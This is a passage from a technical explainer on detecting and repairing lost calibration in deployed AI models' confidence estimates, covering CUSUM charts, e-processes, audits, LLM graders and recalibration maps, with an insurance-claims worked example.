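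before the update: 0.909 × (−0.180) + 0.091 × 0.969 = −0.075

after the update: 0.759 × (−0.180) + 0.241 × 0.969 = 0.097

With a fixed limit of 5, the firm would get its alarm after about 5 / 0.097 = 52 checks. If every checked claim had this confidence, a false alarm would occur about once every 3,000 checks on average.

The speed depends on which answers the firm checks.

| Stated confidence | Right answer adds | Error adds | Average per check after update | Checks to reach 5 |
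|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | −0.168 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 152 |
| 0.909 | −0.180 | 0.969 | 0.097 | 52 |
| 0.969 | −0.133 | 1.594 | 0.128 | 39 |

Answers at 0.750 already go to a clerk, so the firm gets their labels without extra work, but each one provides only a third as much evidence about overconfidence as an answer at 0.909, which the firm would not otherwise check.

The firm keeps accepting claims while it checks. Suppose it checks 5% of its accepted claims, all of which have a confidence of 0.909. By the time it has checked 52, it has accepted 1,040. About 251 of those are wrong, compared with about 95 if the old model were still in use.

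A partial fault is much harder to detect. If only 16% of requests reach the worse model, as in Anthropic's worst hour in 2025, 88.5% of these answers are still right. The sum then changes by −0.048 per check on average, so it keeps falling back towards zero. This chart drifts upwards only when fewer than 84.4% of such answers are right. The firm could tune a chart to the smaller fault, but each error would then add only 0.233 to the sum. The average gain would be 0.0032 per check, so the sum would take about 1,600 checks to reach 5.

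When the firm already suspects a change, it can check faster with a replay set, because the correct answers are on file. Of 500 stored claims to which the model gives a confidence of 0.909, a calibrated model should get about 46 wrong, with a standard deviation of 6. After the full update it would get about 120 wrong. With the partial fault it would get about 58 wrong, which is less than two standard deviations above normal. The replay set can't show that the incoming claims have changed, so it can't replace checks on current work. Its claims may also be easier or harder than average, but they are the same every time, so the firm should compare each result with the set's earlier error count.

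### A calibration curve that moves with the data

A CUSUM chart tests for a change that the user specifies. The system in Sharon Davis's doctoral thesis, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019), instead keeps a running estimate of the calibration curve and raises an alarm when the curve moves away from the diagonal.

The software adjusts the curve after each outcome, using stochastic gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step correction that trains neural networks. In the simplest version, the curve has an intercept a and a slope b, and r(c) is its current estimate of how often answers with confidence c are right. When an outcome z arrives, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the update is

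a becomes a + η × (z − r(c))

b becomes b + η × (z − r(c)) × logit(c)

The step size η controls how fast the curve moves. If η is 0.01 and the curve starts on the diagonal, an error at a confidence of 0.909 lowers the slope by 0.01 × 0.909 × 2.298 = 0.021, and a right answer raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out if 909 of every 1,000 such answers are right. If fewer are right, the slope falls. A larger step size makes the curve show a change sooner but also makes it jumpier. Davis used a method called Adam to regulate the steps.

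For every case, the system records the distance between the stated probability and the current curve. It passes these distances to adaptive windowing (ADWIN), an algorithm that stores a window of recent values and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, the algorithm drops the older part. In the original version of ADWIN, the difference must exceed

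ε = √[(1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/α)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and α is the chosen error level. With 500 cases in each part and α = 0.05, ε is 0.15. That is as large as the gap that opened between confidence and accuracy for the insurance firm's answers at 0.909. Many implementations use a variant with a smaller threshold when the values vary little. Davis's system raises an alarm only when the newer distances are larger, so an improvement in calibration doesn't trigger it.

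After an alarm, the data left in the window should mostly come from after the change, so a hospital can use it to repair the model. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, a 2020 paper from Davis's project, reports that the system accurately detected drift in simulations and clinical case studies, and that in the simulations the windows consisted mainly of data from after the drift began.

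The system's longest hospital test is the Veterans Affairs surgery study by Davis and colleagues, in which it triggered the 12 recalibrations described earlier. Nobody knows the true dates of drift in real data, so the study can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Some early alarms may also have had a cause other than drift. On held-out data from the training year, the number of pneumonia cases was already only 92% of what the model predicted. A recalibration in 2014 could have corrected that initial error.

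The hospitals supplied records of about 160,000 operations a year, each with a known outcome after 30 days. A firm that checks a hundred answers a week has far less data, so its curve would lag or fluctuate much more.

### Alarms that stay valid at any time

A CUSUM chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and the user controls only the average time until it does. An e-process gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks the results.

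It works like a bet against the model's calibration. The firm starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a factor e. The only rule is that if the model is calibrated, the factor must average no more than 1, given everything seen so far. A likelihood ratio satisfies this rule, so the firm can use the same numbers as in the CUSUM chart without taking logarithms. At a confidence of 0.909, a right answer multiplies the stake by 0.836, and an error multiplies it by 2.636. For a calibrated model the average is

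0.909 × 0.836 + 0.091 × 2.636 = 1

The running product M_t = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_t is the e-process. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often it can grow large by luck:

Pr(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. Fair bets don't increase a gambler's money on average, so a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long they play.

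If the firm began betting at the moment of the update, its stake would reach 20 after about 31 checks, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0 and the log of the stake rises by 0.097 per check. But if the firm had already checked 1,000 answers while the model was calibrated, the log of its stake would have fallen to about −75, and it would need about 800 checks after the update to reach 3.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, solves this problem by splitting the stake over every possible starting time. The bet that begins at check τ gets a share w_τ = 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and the shares of all future bets add up to exactly 1. The software doesn't need to follow each bet separately, because the total obeys

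M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t)

If the firm applied this to its likelihood ratios, the bet that begins at check 1,001 would have a share of about one in a million. It would have to grow by a factor of 20 million to reach the threshold by itself, which takes about 173 checks (ln 20,000,000 / 0.097). That is far fewer than 800 but more than three times as many as the CUSUM chart needs. The method takes longer than the chart because it limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the monitor.

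A firm can avoid most of this delay by combining outcome checks with the cheap tests of the model's outputs. If a log-probability test signals a change, the firm can start a new e-process with a full stake, and about 31 checks would be enough to confirm an update like the one in the example. Each new e-process has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so a firm that expects many signals should start each one with a smaller stake.

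### Detecting change instead of miscalibration

Farran built the split bet into a monitor called PITMonitor, which doesn't test whether the model is calibrated. It tests whether the relationship between predictions and outcomes has changed. For each case it calculates the probability integral transform,

U = F(y)

where F is the model's predicted cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. If a model predicts a quantity and the actual value falls at the 90th percentile of its prediction, U is 0.9. For a calibrated model, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An overconfident model produces too many values near the two ends.

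PITMonitor then ranks each new U among all the values so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1:

p_t = (R_t − 1 + V_t) / t

Here R_t is the rank and V_t is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps between ranks. If nothing has changed, the newest value is equally likely to have any rank, so p_t is spread evenly even when the model is badly calibrated. After a change, the new values of p cluster. The monitor divides the range into 100 bins and gives higher scores to bins where earlier values of p have fallen more often. A new value that falls in a bin with 3% of the running count scores 3, because an even spread would put 1% there.

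The monitor therefore raises no alarm for a model that has always been overconfident by the same amount. This suits a deployer that worries about silent updates and already has a recalibration map, since an alarm means the map may no longer fit, but not one that never checked whether its estimates were calibrated. The monitor also reacts to improvements, though these can invalidate a recalibration map too. A histogram of U after the alarm helps show the direction of the change.

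Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. ADWIN was the strongest competitor.

| | False alarms before the change | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |

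PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm, but ADWIN was faster in all three settings and had fewer false alarms. The reason to prefer PITMonitor is its guarantee, because ADWIN limits errors only within a single window and the number of windows keeps growing. ADWIN tracked the size of the prediction errors here, without Davis's calibration curve, so it could have missed a change that altered only the stated uncertainty.

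Local change was by far the hardest for PITMonitor to detect. It affected only some kinds of input at first and spread in three steps, so most early cases looked normal and the evidence built up slowly. A change that comes after a long stable period can be even harder to detect. The ranks compare each new case with all earlier ones, so cases from after the change gradually join the comparison group, and the signal can fade before the monitor has learned which ranks to bet on. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time.

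The benchmark used predictions of a continuous quantity. When the outcome is only right or wrong, F(y) takes two values for a given confidence, and the monitor needs random numbers to spread them out. This adds noise, so PITMonitor may be slower to detect lost calibration in an AI model's confidence estimates than it was on the benchmark.

The other results show the risk of relying on default settings. The Page-Hinkley detector, a standard tool in machine-learning software, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams. Franck and colleagues point out that it is mathematically equivalent to a basic CUSUM chart. The formula is sound, and the false alarms occurred because nobody had set the limit to suit the data.

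### Separating the slope from the level

After an alarm, a deployer also needs to know what kind of calibration has been lost, because a change in level is easier to repair than a change in slope. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) presents a monitor designed to tell the two apart in models that predict which mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the model's predictions are too low for everyone, but the model may still be as good at telling likely from unlikely cases.

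Xu removes the level from the calculation by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and asking only which loans they were. The same idea works for the insurance firm. Suppose it checks two answers, with confidences of 0.909 and 0.750, and finds that exactly one is right. With calibration slope b, the probability that the right one is the more confident answer is

e^(b × 2.298) / (e^(b × 2.298) + e^(b × 1.099))

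The calibration intercept cancels out because it would multiply every term by the same amount. The probability is 0.77 when the slope b is 1 and 0.65 when b is 0.5. Many such comparisons reveal the slope, even if an update has also made all the answers more or less accurate. Xu multiplies the monthly likelihood ratios into an e-process, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm if the slope stays above a chosen minimum. A separate monitor tracks the level.

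Xu applied the monitors to mortgage data from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans, covering 1.3 million loans from 1999 to 2025. Xu retrained one model every January and kept others frozen. In the final test period, which began in January 2016, the level monitor raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and a frozen one. The e-process for the slope never raised an alarm. Its minimum was 0.646, well below the model's initial slope of 0.759, so it wasn't meant to react to small changes.

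A more sensitive rule tests for any change in slope by comparing estimates from different starting months. It signalled a fall in slope for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. The rise is doubtful because the average estimated slope was slightly lower after that date than before it. This rule also has a weaker guarantee, which is that false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average.

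Ignoring the level makes detection slower. In simulations, a version of the slope monitor that restarts continually detected a drop in the slope from 1 to 0.55 in 99% of cases, but with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM chart based on the scores took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of cases where the level had changed a lot and the slope had not. A monitor that took 45 months would be useless against silent updates, but the number of labelled outcomes matters more than the number of months, and a deployer may collect outcomes much faster than a lender does.

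### What each method guarantees

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Change that causes an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM | Average wait between false alarms, which the user sets | The shift or slope that the user specified | Slow or blind to other changes |
| Moving calibration curve with ADWIN | Holds within a window, not over the whole period | Any increase in distance from the diagonal that the curve can follow | Needs many outcomes |
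| PITMonitor | At most 5% over its whole life | Any lasting change, including improvement | Slow when only some cases change |
| Xu's e-process for the slope | At most 5% over its whole life | Slope below a chosen minimum | Slow, and unaffected by the level |

For most deployers, the CUSUM chart seems the best starting point. It is quick and simple, and it can be tuned to detect the change that would do the most damage. An occasional false alarm does little harm if the response is to run a replay set. The stronger guarantee of an e-process is worth the delay when an alarm has serious consequences, such as switching off an automated system or accusing a provider of breaking a contract.

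The CUSUM chart's limits assume that the model was calibrated at the start and that the outcomes are independent. PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that the stream of cases is stable, so a seasonal change in the mix of claims could set it off. With any of these methods, an alarm alone doesn't show whether the model or the cases changed.

### Miscalibration that an overall check misses

An overall check can show good calibration while some groups of cases have badly wrong estimates. Suppose that a quarter of the insurance firm's claims concern cars and the rest concern homes. After an update, the model is right on 75.9% of car claims with a stated confidence of 0.909 and on 95.9% of such home claims. The overall share is

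0.25 × 0.759 + 0.75 × 0.959 = 0.909

For answers at one level of confidence, the average change in the CUSUM chart depends only on the overall share of right answers. That share is unchanged, so the average stays at −0.075 per check, although 241 of every 1,000 accepted car claims are now wrong. A separate chart for car claims would rise by an average of 0.097 per check and reach 5 after about 52 checks. Only one checked claim in four concerns a car, so this would take about 208 checks in total.

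A calibration check that fits a straight line can also miss errors that change direction across the range of predictions. Ebrahim fitted a model of hospital readmission on 35,000 patients with diabetes and tested it on another 35,000. It predicted too many readmissions in the highest-risk tenth of patients, 16.9% compared with an actual 15.2%, but too few for patients with predicted risks of 7% to 11%. These opposite errors largely cancel out in a straight-line fit. Ebrahim's grouped test found clear miscalibration, while a version limited to the intercept and slope did not. A standard test on individual patients did find that the slope was too low, at 0.85, but the slope alone doesn't show that predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the top.

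Separate charts work only for groups that the deployer thought of in advance. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether any badly calibrated group exists. The test uses part of the checked cases to train several models that predict z − c, the gap between outcome and stated probability, from each case's characteristics. It then sorts the remaining cases by predicted gap, largest first, and keeps a running total of the actual gaps, weighted by the predicted ones. If a badly calibrated group exists, its members are concentrated near the front, and the total climbs steeply before levelling off or falling. The test compares the total's highest point with the peaks from simulated outcomes for a model within the permitted error.

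Feng and colleagues tried the test on a model that predicted death within a year for patients of a San Francisco hospital. They allowed an error of 2.5 percentage points and used between 4,000 and 8,000 patients for each audit. The new test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the older methods. Using it, they found that patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40% had a higher true risk than predicted. An auditor who checked calibration by age alone, or by predicted risk alone, could have missed this group.

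The test is a single audit, so repeating it every month brings back the problem of repeated looks, and checking many groups separately makes it worse. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 40 kinds of patient whose true risk lay exactly on a decision threshold. With ordinary 95% intervals, at least one of the 40 appeared to be off the threshold in 18.9% of simulations after one look, 65.1% after 8 looks and 76.2% after 20. Intervals that allowed for every group and every look kept this error rate at about 0.5%. For 8 looks they had to be 1.9 times as wide, so a deployer would need nearly four times as many checked answers per group to get the same precision. A firm with few labels can therefore monitor only a few groups closely, and it makes sense to choose those where wrong answers do the most harm.

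## What if outcomes arrive late, are rare, or are altered by the decisions?

CUSUM charts and e-processes work only if someone soon learns whether the answers in a representative sample were right. In practice, labels are often late, scarce or available only for some kinds of answers.

Suppose the insurance firm learns of a mistake only when a customer appeals, and customers have 90 days to do so. It accepts 100 claims a day at a confidence of 0.909, and a silent update cuts the accuracy of these decisions to 0.759. By the time the first appeal period ends, the firm has accepted 9,000 claims, with about 1,350 more errors than the old model would have made. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes a year, which implies a 19% chance that the model has changed again within those 90 days. The first labels to arrive are also misleading. They are nearly all errors, because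 an appeal can reveal an error within days, but a claim counts as right only after 90 days without one. The firm should therefore measure accuracy only on batches of claims whose appeal periods have all ended.

The answers people check may also be untypical. The firm's clerks review claims below 0.90, so the firm learns little from them about the claims above it. Customers complain about some accepted claims but seldom about overpayments, so complaints would not rise if an update made only overpayments more common. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy mainly after a positive test, so their records contain few of the cancers that the test missed.

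Errors are also rare among the most confident answers. If answers at 0.99 are calibrated, 100 checks should find about one error. If their accuracy has fallen to 97%, the error rate has tripled, but there is still a 19% chance that 100 checks will find at most one error. Even if no check finds an error, the firm needs 299 checks before it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these answers are wrong (0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.05).

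### Decisions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In medicine, acting on a prediction usually makes the predicted outcome less likely, because doctors try to prevent it.

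Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book an early follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 40% risk without an appointment, and that an appointment halves it. If 80 patients get one, 16 of them return to hospital, along with 8 of the other 20. In total, 24 patients return rather than the predicted 40, so the model seems to overstate the risk by 16 percentage points, even though 40% was the correct risk without an appointment.

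Acting on an AI answer often doesn't change whether it was correct. Paying a claim, for example, doesn't change whether it should have been paid. But when a model forecasts an event that staff then try to prevent, their actions can change the outcome. Reviewers who see the model's answer before judging it may also lean towards agreeing, which would make their labels overstate the model's accuracy.

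In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a hospital can monitor calibration using only the patients who received standard care. Their example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Patients who get only standard care mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks among them shifts as doctors' trust in the model changes, so an average over these patients is misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare predicted and observed risk at each level of predicted risk. Let f be the predicted risk, let A = 0 mean standard care, and let Y₀ be 1 if the patient would develop shock under standard care. The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions.

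Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without it:

Pr(Y₀ = 1 | f = q, A = 0) = Pr(Y₀ = 1 | f = q)

This holds if doctors decide by the predicted risk alone. If they also consider recorded facts such as age, the hospital can compare patients of similar age.

Time-constant selection bias allows doctors to use information that isn't in the records, as long as the resulting bias at each level of risk stays the same:

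Pr(Y₀ = 1 | f = q) − Pr(Y₀ = 1 | f = q, A = 0) = h(q) at all times

For example, doctors might give extra treatment to the patients who look sickest. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% would develop shock under standard care, but only 25% of those who actually receive it do. If the true risk rises to 40%, the observed rate rises to 35%. Both observed rates are too low, but the 10-point increase is correct.

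Hospital records can't confirm either assumption, because nobody knows how the treated patients would have fared without treatment.

Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart on this basis and set the chance of a false alarm at 10% over the whole monitoring period. In simulations with stable data and continually retrained models, the chart met this target when it measured shifts in the risk itself. It raised more false alarms when it measured shifts in log-odds, but they never occurred in more than 20% of runs. The preprint *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that false alarms exceed the target when the hospital has too few early cases to establish how the model normally performs.

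Heavy reliance on the model made real problems harder to detect. In one simulation, the true risk changed most for the patients with the highest predicted risk, but doctors treated nearly all of them, leaving few under standard care in whom the change could be detected. A common alternative is inverse probability weighting, which counts each patient under standard care 1/π times, where π is the probability that such a patient receives only standard care. If doctors treat 95% of similar patients, the remaining 5% each count as 20. When doctors trusted the model heavily, a chart based on these weights never detected the change, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true probabilities. Their own chart also performs worse when its assumptions fail. In the preprint's worst case, doctors began to rely on an unrecorded factor just as the risk changed, and the chart's power fell by 30%.

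They also applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia, using records from a San Francisco hospital. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, but the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug change could have violated the analysis's assumption of conditional exchangeability, so the alarm does not clearly prove that the model had lost calibration.

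Assigning treatment at random removes the need for either assumption, but it is often unethical and doesn't always speed up detection. In the 2023 paper's simulations, randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the risk changed for patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that group. A deployer of an AI model can randomise more easily, because it can check a random sample of answers without changing how it treats anyone.

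### Random audits

In a random audit, the firm picks accepted claims by lot and a clerk works out the right answer without seeing the model's. This deals with selective checking and removes most of the delay, although a clerk's judgment may differ from the eventual result of an appeal. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the firm needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the firm needs n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 384 checks. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The total number of claims hardly matters, since a firm with 10,000 accepted claims needs about 370 checks and one with a million needs 384. But each group that the firm wants to estimate separately needs its own 384 checks, so five confidence bands need about 1,900.

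An audit of 384 claims would easily reveal the fall in accuracy from 90.9% to 75.9%. It could miss the partial fault from the earlier example, because that fault would lower accuracy by only 2.4 points, less than the margin of error.

The firm can use its checks better by sampling more heavily where errors cost more. Suppose it has accepted 9,000 small claims and 1,000 large ones. A plain random sample of 384 would include only about 38 large claims. The firm instead checks 200 large and 184 small ones, and finds 30 and 15 errors. Each checked claim then stands for 1/π claims, where π is its chance of selection. A large claim stands for 5 and a small one for 48.9:

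error rate = (30 × 5 + 15 × 48.9) / 10,000 = 8.8%

Without the weights, the firm would report 45/384 = 11.7%. The margin for large claims shrinks from about 11 points to 5, while the margin for all claims grows from 2.8 to 3.6. The same weights failed in the sepsis simulation, but here the firm sets the probabilities itself and can keep them well above zero. It must record the probabilities before checking the claims. If a clerk adds claims that look suspicious, the firm should leave them out of the estimate because they have no known probability.

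### Paired comparisons on a replay set

When an audit finds that accuracy has fallen, a replay set can help show whether the model or the claims changed. If accuracy falls both in the audit and on the replay set, the model has probably changed. If it falls only in the audit, the claims have probably changed, although an update could also have harmed a kind of claim that the replay set doesn't contain.

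The firm should compare the two runs claim by claim. For claim i, let c be the confidence and z the correctness before the suspected update, and let c′ and z′ be the values after it. The change in Brier score is

dᵢ = (c′ᵢ − z′ᵢ)² − (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

and the 95% interval for the average change is roughly

mean of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √n

Suppose the partial fault raises the number of errors on 500 stored claims, all with a confidence of 0.909, from 46 to 58 by changing 14 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Each new error adds 0.909² − 0.091² = 0.818 to the total squared error and each correction subtracts the same amount, so the average rises by 12 × 0.818 / 500 = 0.020, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.032. If the same error counts came from two separate sets of 500 claims, the interval would run from −0.011 to 0.051, and the firm couldn't rule out chance.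 Using the same claims both times narrows the interval because the 484 claims whose results didn't change add almost no noise.

Much of this advantage disappears if the model's answers vary from run to run. If this variation flips another 20 answers in each direction, the interval widens to between −0.004 and 0.044. Sending each claim several times and averaging its scores reduces the effect of this variation. When the differences are very uneven, resampling the claims gives a more reliable interval. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used a paired bootstrap of this kind to compare confidence estimates on identical student answers.

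Replay sets deteriorate in three ways. Their contents can leak into training data if they appear in public documents or a provider trains on customers' requests. The new model may then do well on the stored claims and badly on new ones. The answers can also become outdated, for instance when the firm changes its policy terms. And the set can stop representing current work when the firm starts selling a new kind of insurance.

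The firm can limit all three problems by regularly adding newly audited claims and retiring old ones. It should store the model's answer and confidence for each claim at the time of the audit. A model that does much better on old claims than on equally difficult recent ones may have been trained on the old ones.

### AI models as graders

A second AI model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few human checks, but it also makes errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested language models as graders on four datasets. The best grader on each dataset was between 68% and 90% accurate, and no model was best on all four. One of the stronger models changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. Asking the same grader repeatedly hardly helped, because it tended to repeat its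 mistakes. On one dataset, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

A grader's own confidence doesn't reliably identify its errors. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on grading school and university science answers. Average accuracy was about 70% to 78%, depending on the dataset and model size. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.166, and 86% of the stated and token-based confidences were above 0.8. Newer commercial models may do better, but a deployer would have to verify that on its own work.

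Grading errors can hide part of a loss of accuracy. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Before the update to the insurance firm's model, it would mark 0.909 × 0.9 + 0.091 × 0.3 = 84.5% of answers as right. Afterwards it would mark 75.5% as right, so the true fall of 15 points would look like a fall of 9.

A rented grader can also change silently, and comparisons of named versions show how much this could matter. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of conference papers that the grader would accept fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and 53 between two versions of Gemini. Repeating the test with the same version changed the verdict on five papers at most. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the research proposals ranked in the top 30%. The newer version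 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. But Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

There is less evidence of silent changes to graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, because some of the model names could point to new versions without notice. It found no silent drift, but it covered only that short period.

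*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a replay set to the grader. People label a fixed set of answers, and the current grader regularly rescores them. Changes in the monitored model can't affect these stored answers, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader partway through a simulated stream, and an e-process on the gap identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. A standard test repeated on a moving window raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

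When the monitored model's scores and the gap both trigger alarms at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader. This is a weakness for a deployer that rents both models from one provider, because a single update could alter both. The deployer would have to check some answers by hand to learn whether the monitored model had also become worse.

### Combining machine and human grades

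Prediction-powered inference uses many machine grades to estimate accuracy and a few human ones to correct the machine's bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator as

accuracy = (share the machine passes in the large set) − (share the machine passes in the human-checked set − share the humans pass there)

Suppose a grader passes 84% of 10,000 claims. On another 384 chosen at random, it passes 83% and the clerks pass 89%. The estimated share of claims the clerks would pass is 0.84 − (0.83 − 0.89) = 0.90. Any error from the grader being too strict or too lenient cancels on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is.

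A bad grader can still make the estimate less precise. With n machine-graded and m human-checked claims, where p is the share the machine passes, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(machine grade − human grade)/m

When the machine grader and the clerks often disagree, the second term can exceed the variance from the human checks alone. A version called PPI++ multiplies the machine's contribution by a factor λ, which the user can lower towards zero if the grader is poor. The table applies the formulas in Chen and colleagues to 384 human checks, 10,000 machine grades and a true accuracy of 90%, using the best λ for each grader.

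| Grader | Margin, human checks only | Margin, plain method | Margin, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 3.0 points | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 3.0 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

PPI++ with the better grader is as precise as about 690 human checks. The plain method with the worse grader is less precise than using the human checks alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly concluded that another correction is more precise than human grading alone only in some conditions.

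The human-checked claims must be a random sample, or the firm must weight them by their chances of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people check. A firm that checks more claims of a certain type after finding errors there needs a version designed for that. The same grader model must also score both the checked and unchecked claims. If it changes silently, the old human checks no longer measure its bias, and the firm needs new ones.

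In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for continuous monitoring while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They monitored a language model that answered exam-style questions, using one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with machine labels added. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and an automatically adjusted λ, it came at about step 450, which cut the delay by about a third compared with human labels alone.

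That experiment tracked errors, but the method also works with the Brier score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, using the classifier's own predictions in place of a separate grader. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 with human labels alone.

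## How should a broken confidence estimate be repaired?

A deployer can repair a broken confidence estimate by fitting a new recalibration map on checked answers from the changed model. This makes stated confidence match accuracy again, but it can't make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The main decision is how much to re-estimate. A map with more parameters can correct more kinds of error, but it also needs more checked answers and can make the estimate worse when there are too few.

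### The updating ladder

Biostatisticians order the possible updates to a clinical prediction model from the smallest change to the largest. Take a regression model that uses p predictors, such as age and blood pressure, to calculate a patient's log-odds of some outcome:

Z₀ = α + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p

| Update | New log-odds | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a + Z₀ | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | a + b × Z₀ | 2 |
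| Some coefficients | a + b × Z₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_k x_k | k + 2 |
| Whole model | a + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p, with every coefficient new | p + 1 |

A new intercept corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average, a new slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average, and new coefficients change each predictor's weight. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers that give such guidance and found broad agreement that the first two updates are often enough when the new patients resemble the old ones. Re-estimating coefficients makes sense when the predictors' effects have changed, but it takes more data.

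A deployer can't re-estimate anything inside a rented language model. It can treat the model's output as Z₀, though, by putting logit(c) in its place, where c is the stated confidence. The first two updates then work as they do in medicine. The deployer can also fit a flexible curve, or add predictors of its own to the map:

logit(new confidence) = a + b × logit(c) + γ × (1 for a car claim, 0 otherwise)

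These repairs have other names in machine learning. With two options, temperature scaling changes only the slope, setting b = 1/T for a temperature T. With more options, it needs the probability of every option, not just the top one. Platt scaling changes both a and b, and isotonic regression is one way to fit a flexible curve.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* compared these maps on Laya, a small open model that chooses from a list of options, fitting a separate map for each type of question. Temperature scaling nearly reached its best result with 10 checked answers per type. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similarly low calibration error, and isotonic regression about 80. With 40 or more answers per type, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling. Using one temperature for all types raised the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to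 0.173, because questions with 12 options needed lower confidence and questions with three to five needed higher.

A deployer should test a new map on answers that weren't used to fit it. In the comparison, isotonic regression had an average error of zero on the answers used to fit it and 0.108 on others.

### Choosing how much to change

Testing every possible update separately against the old model gives chance several opportunities to produce a false positive. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, proposed a fixed order of tests that keeps the overall error rate close to the chosen level. Each test uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a larger model and a smaller one. The procedure has four steps:

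1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Compare a refit of the whole model with the old model, using p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the old model.
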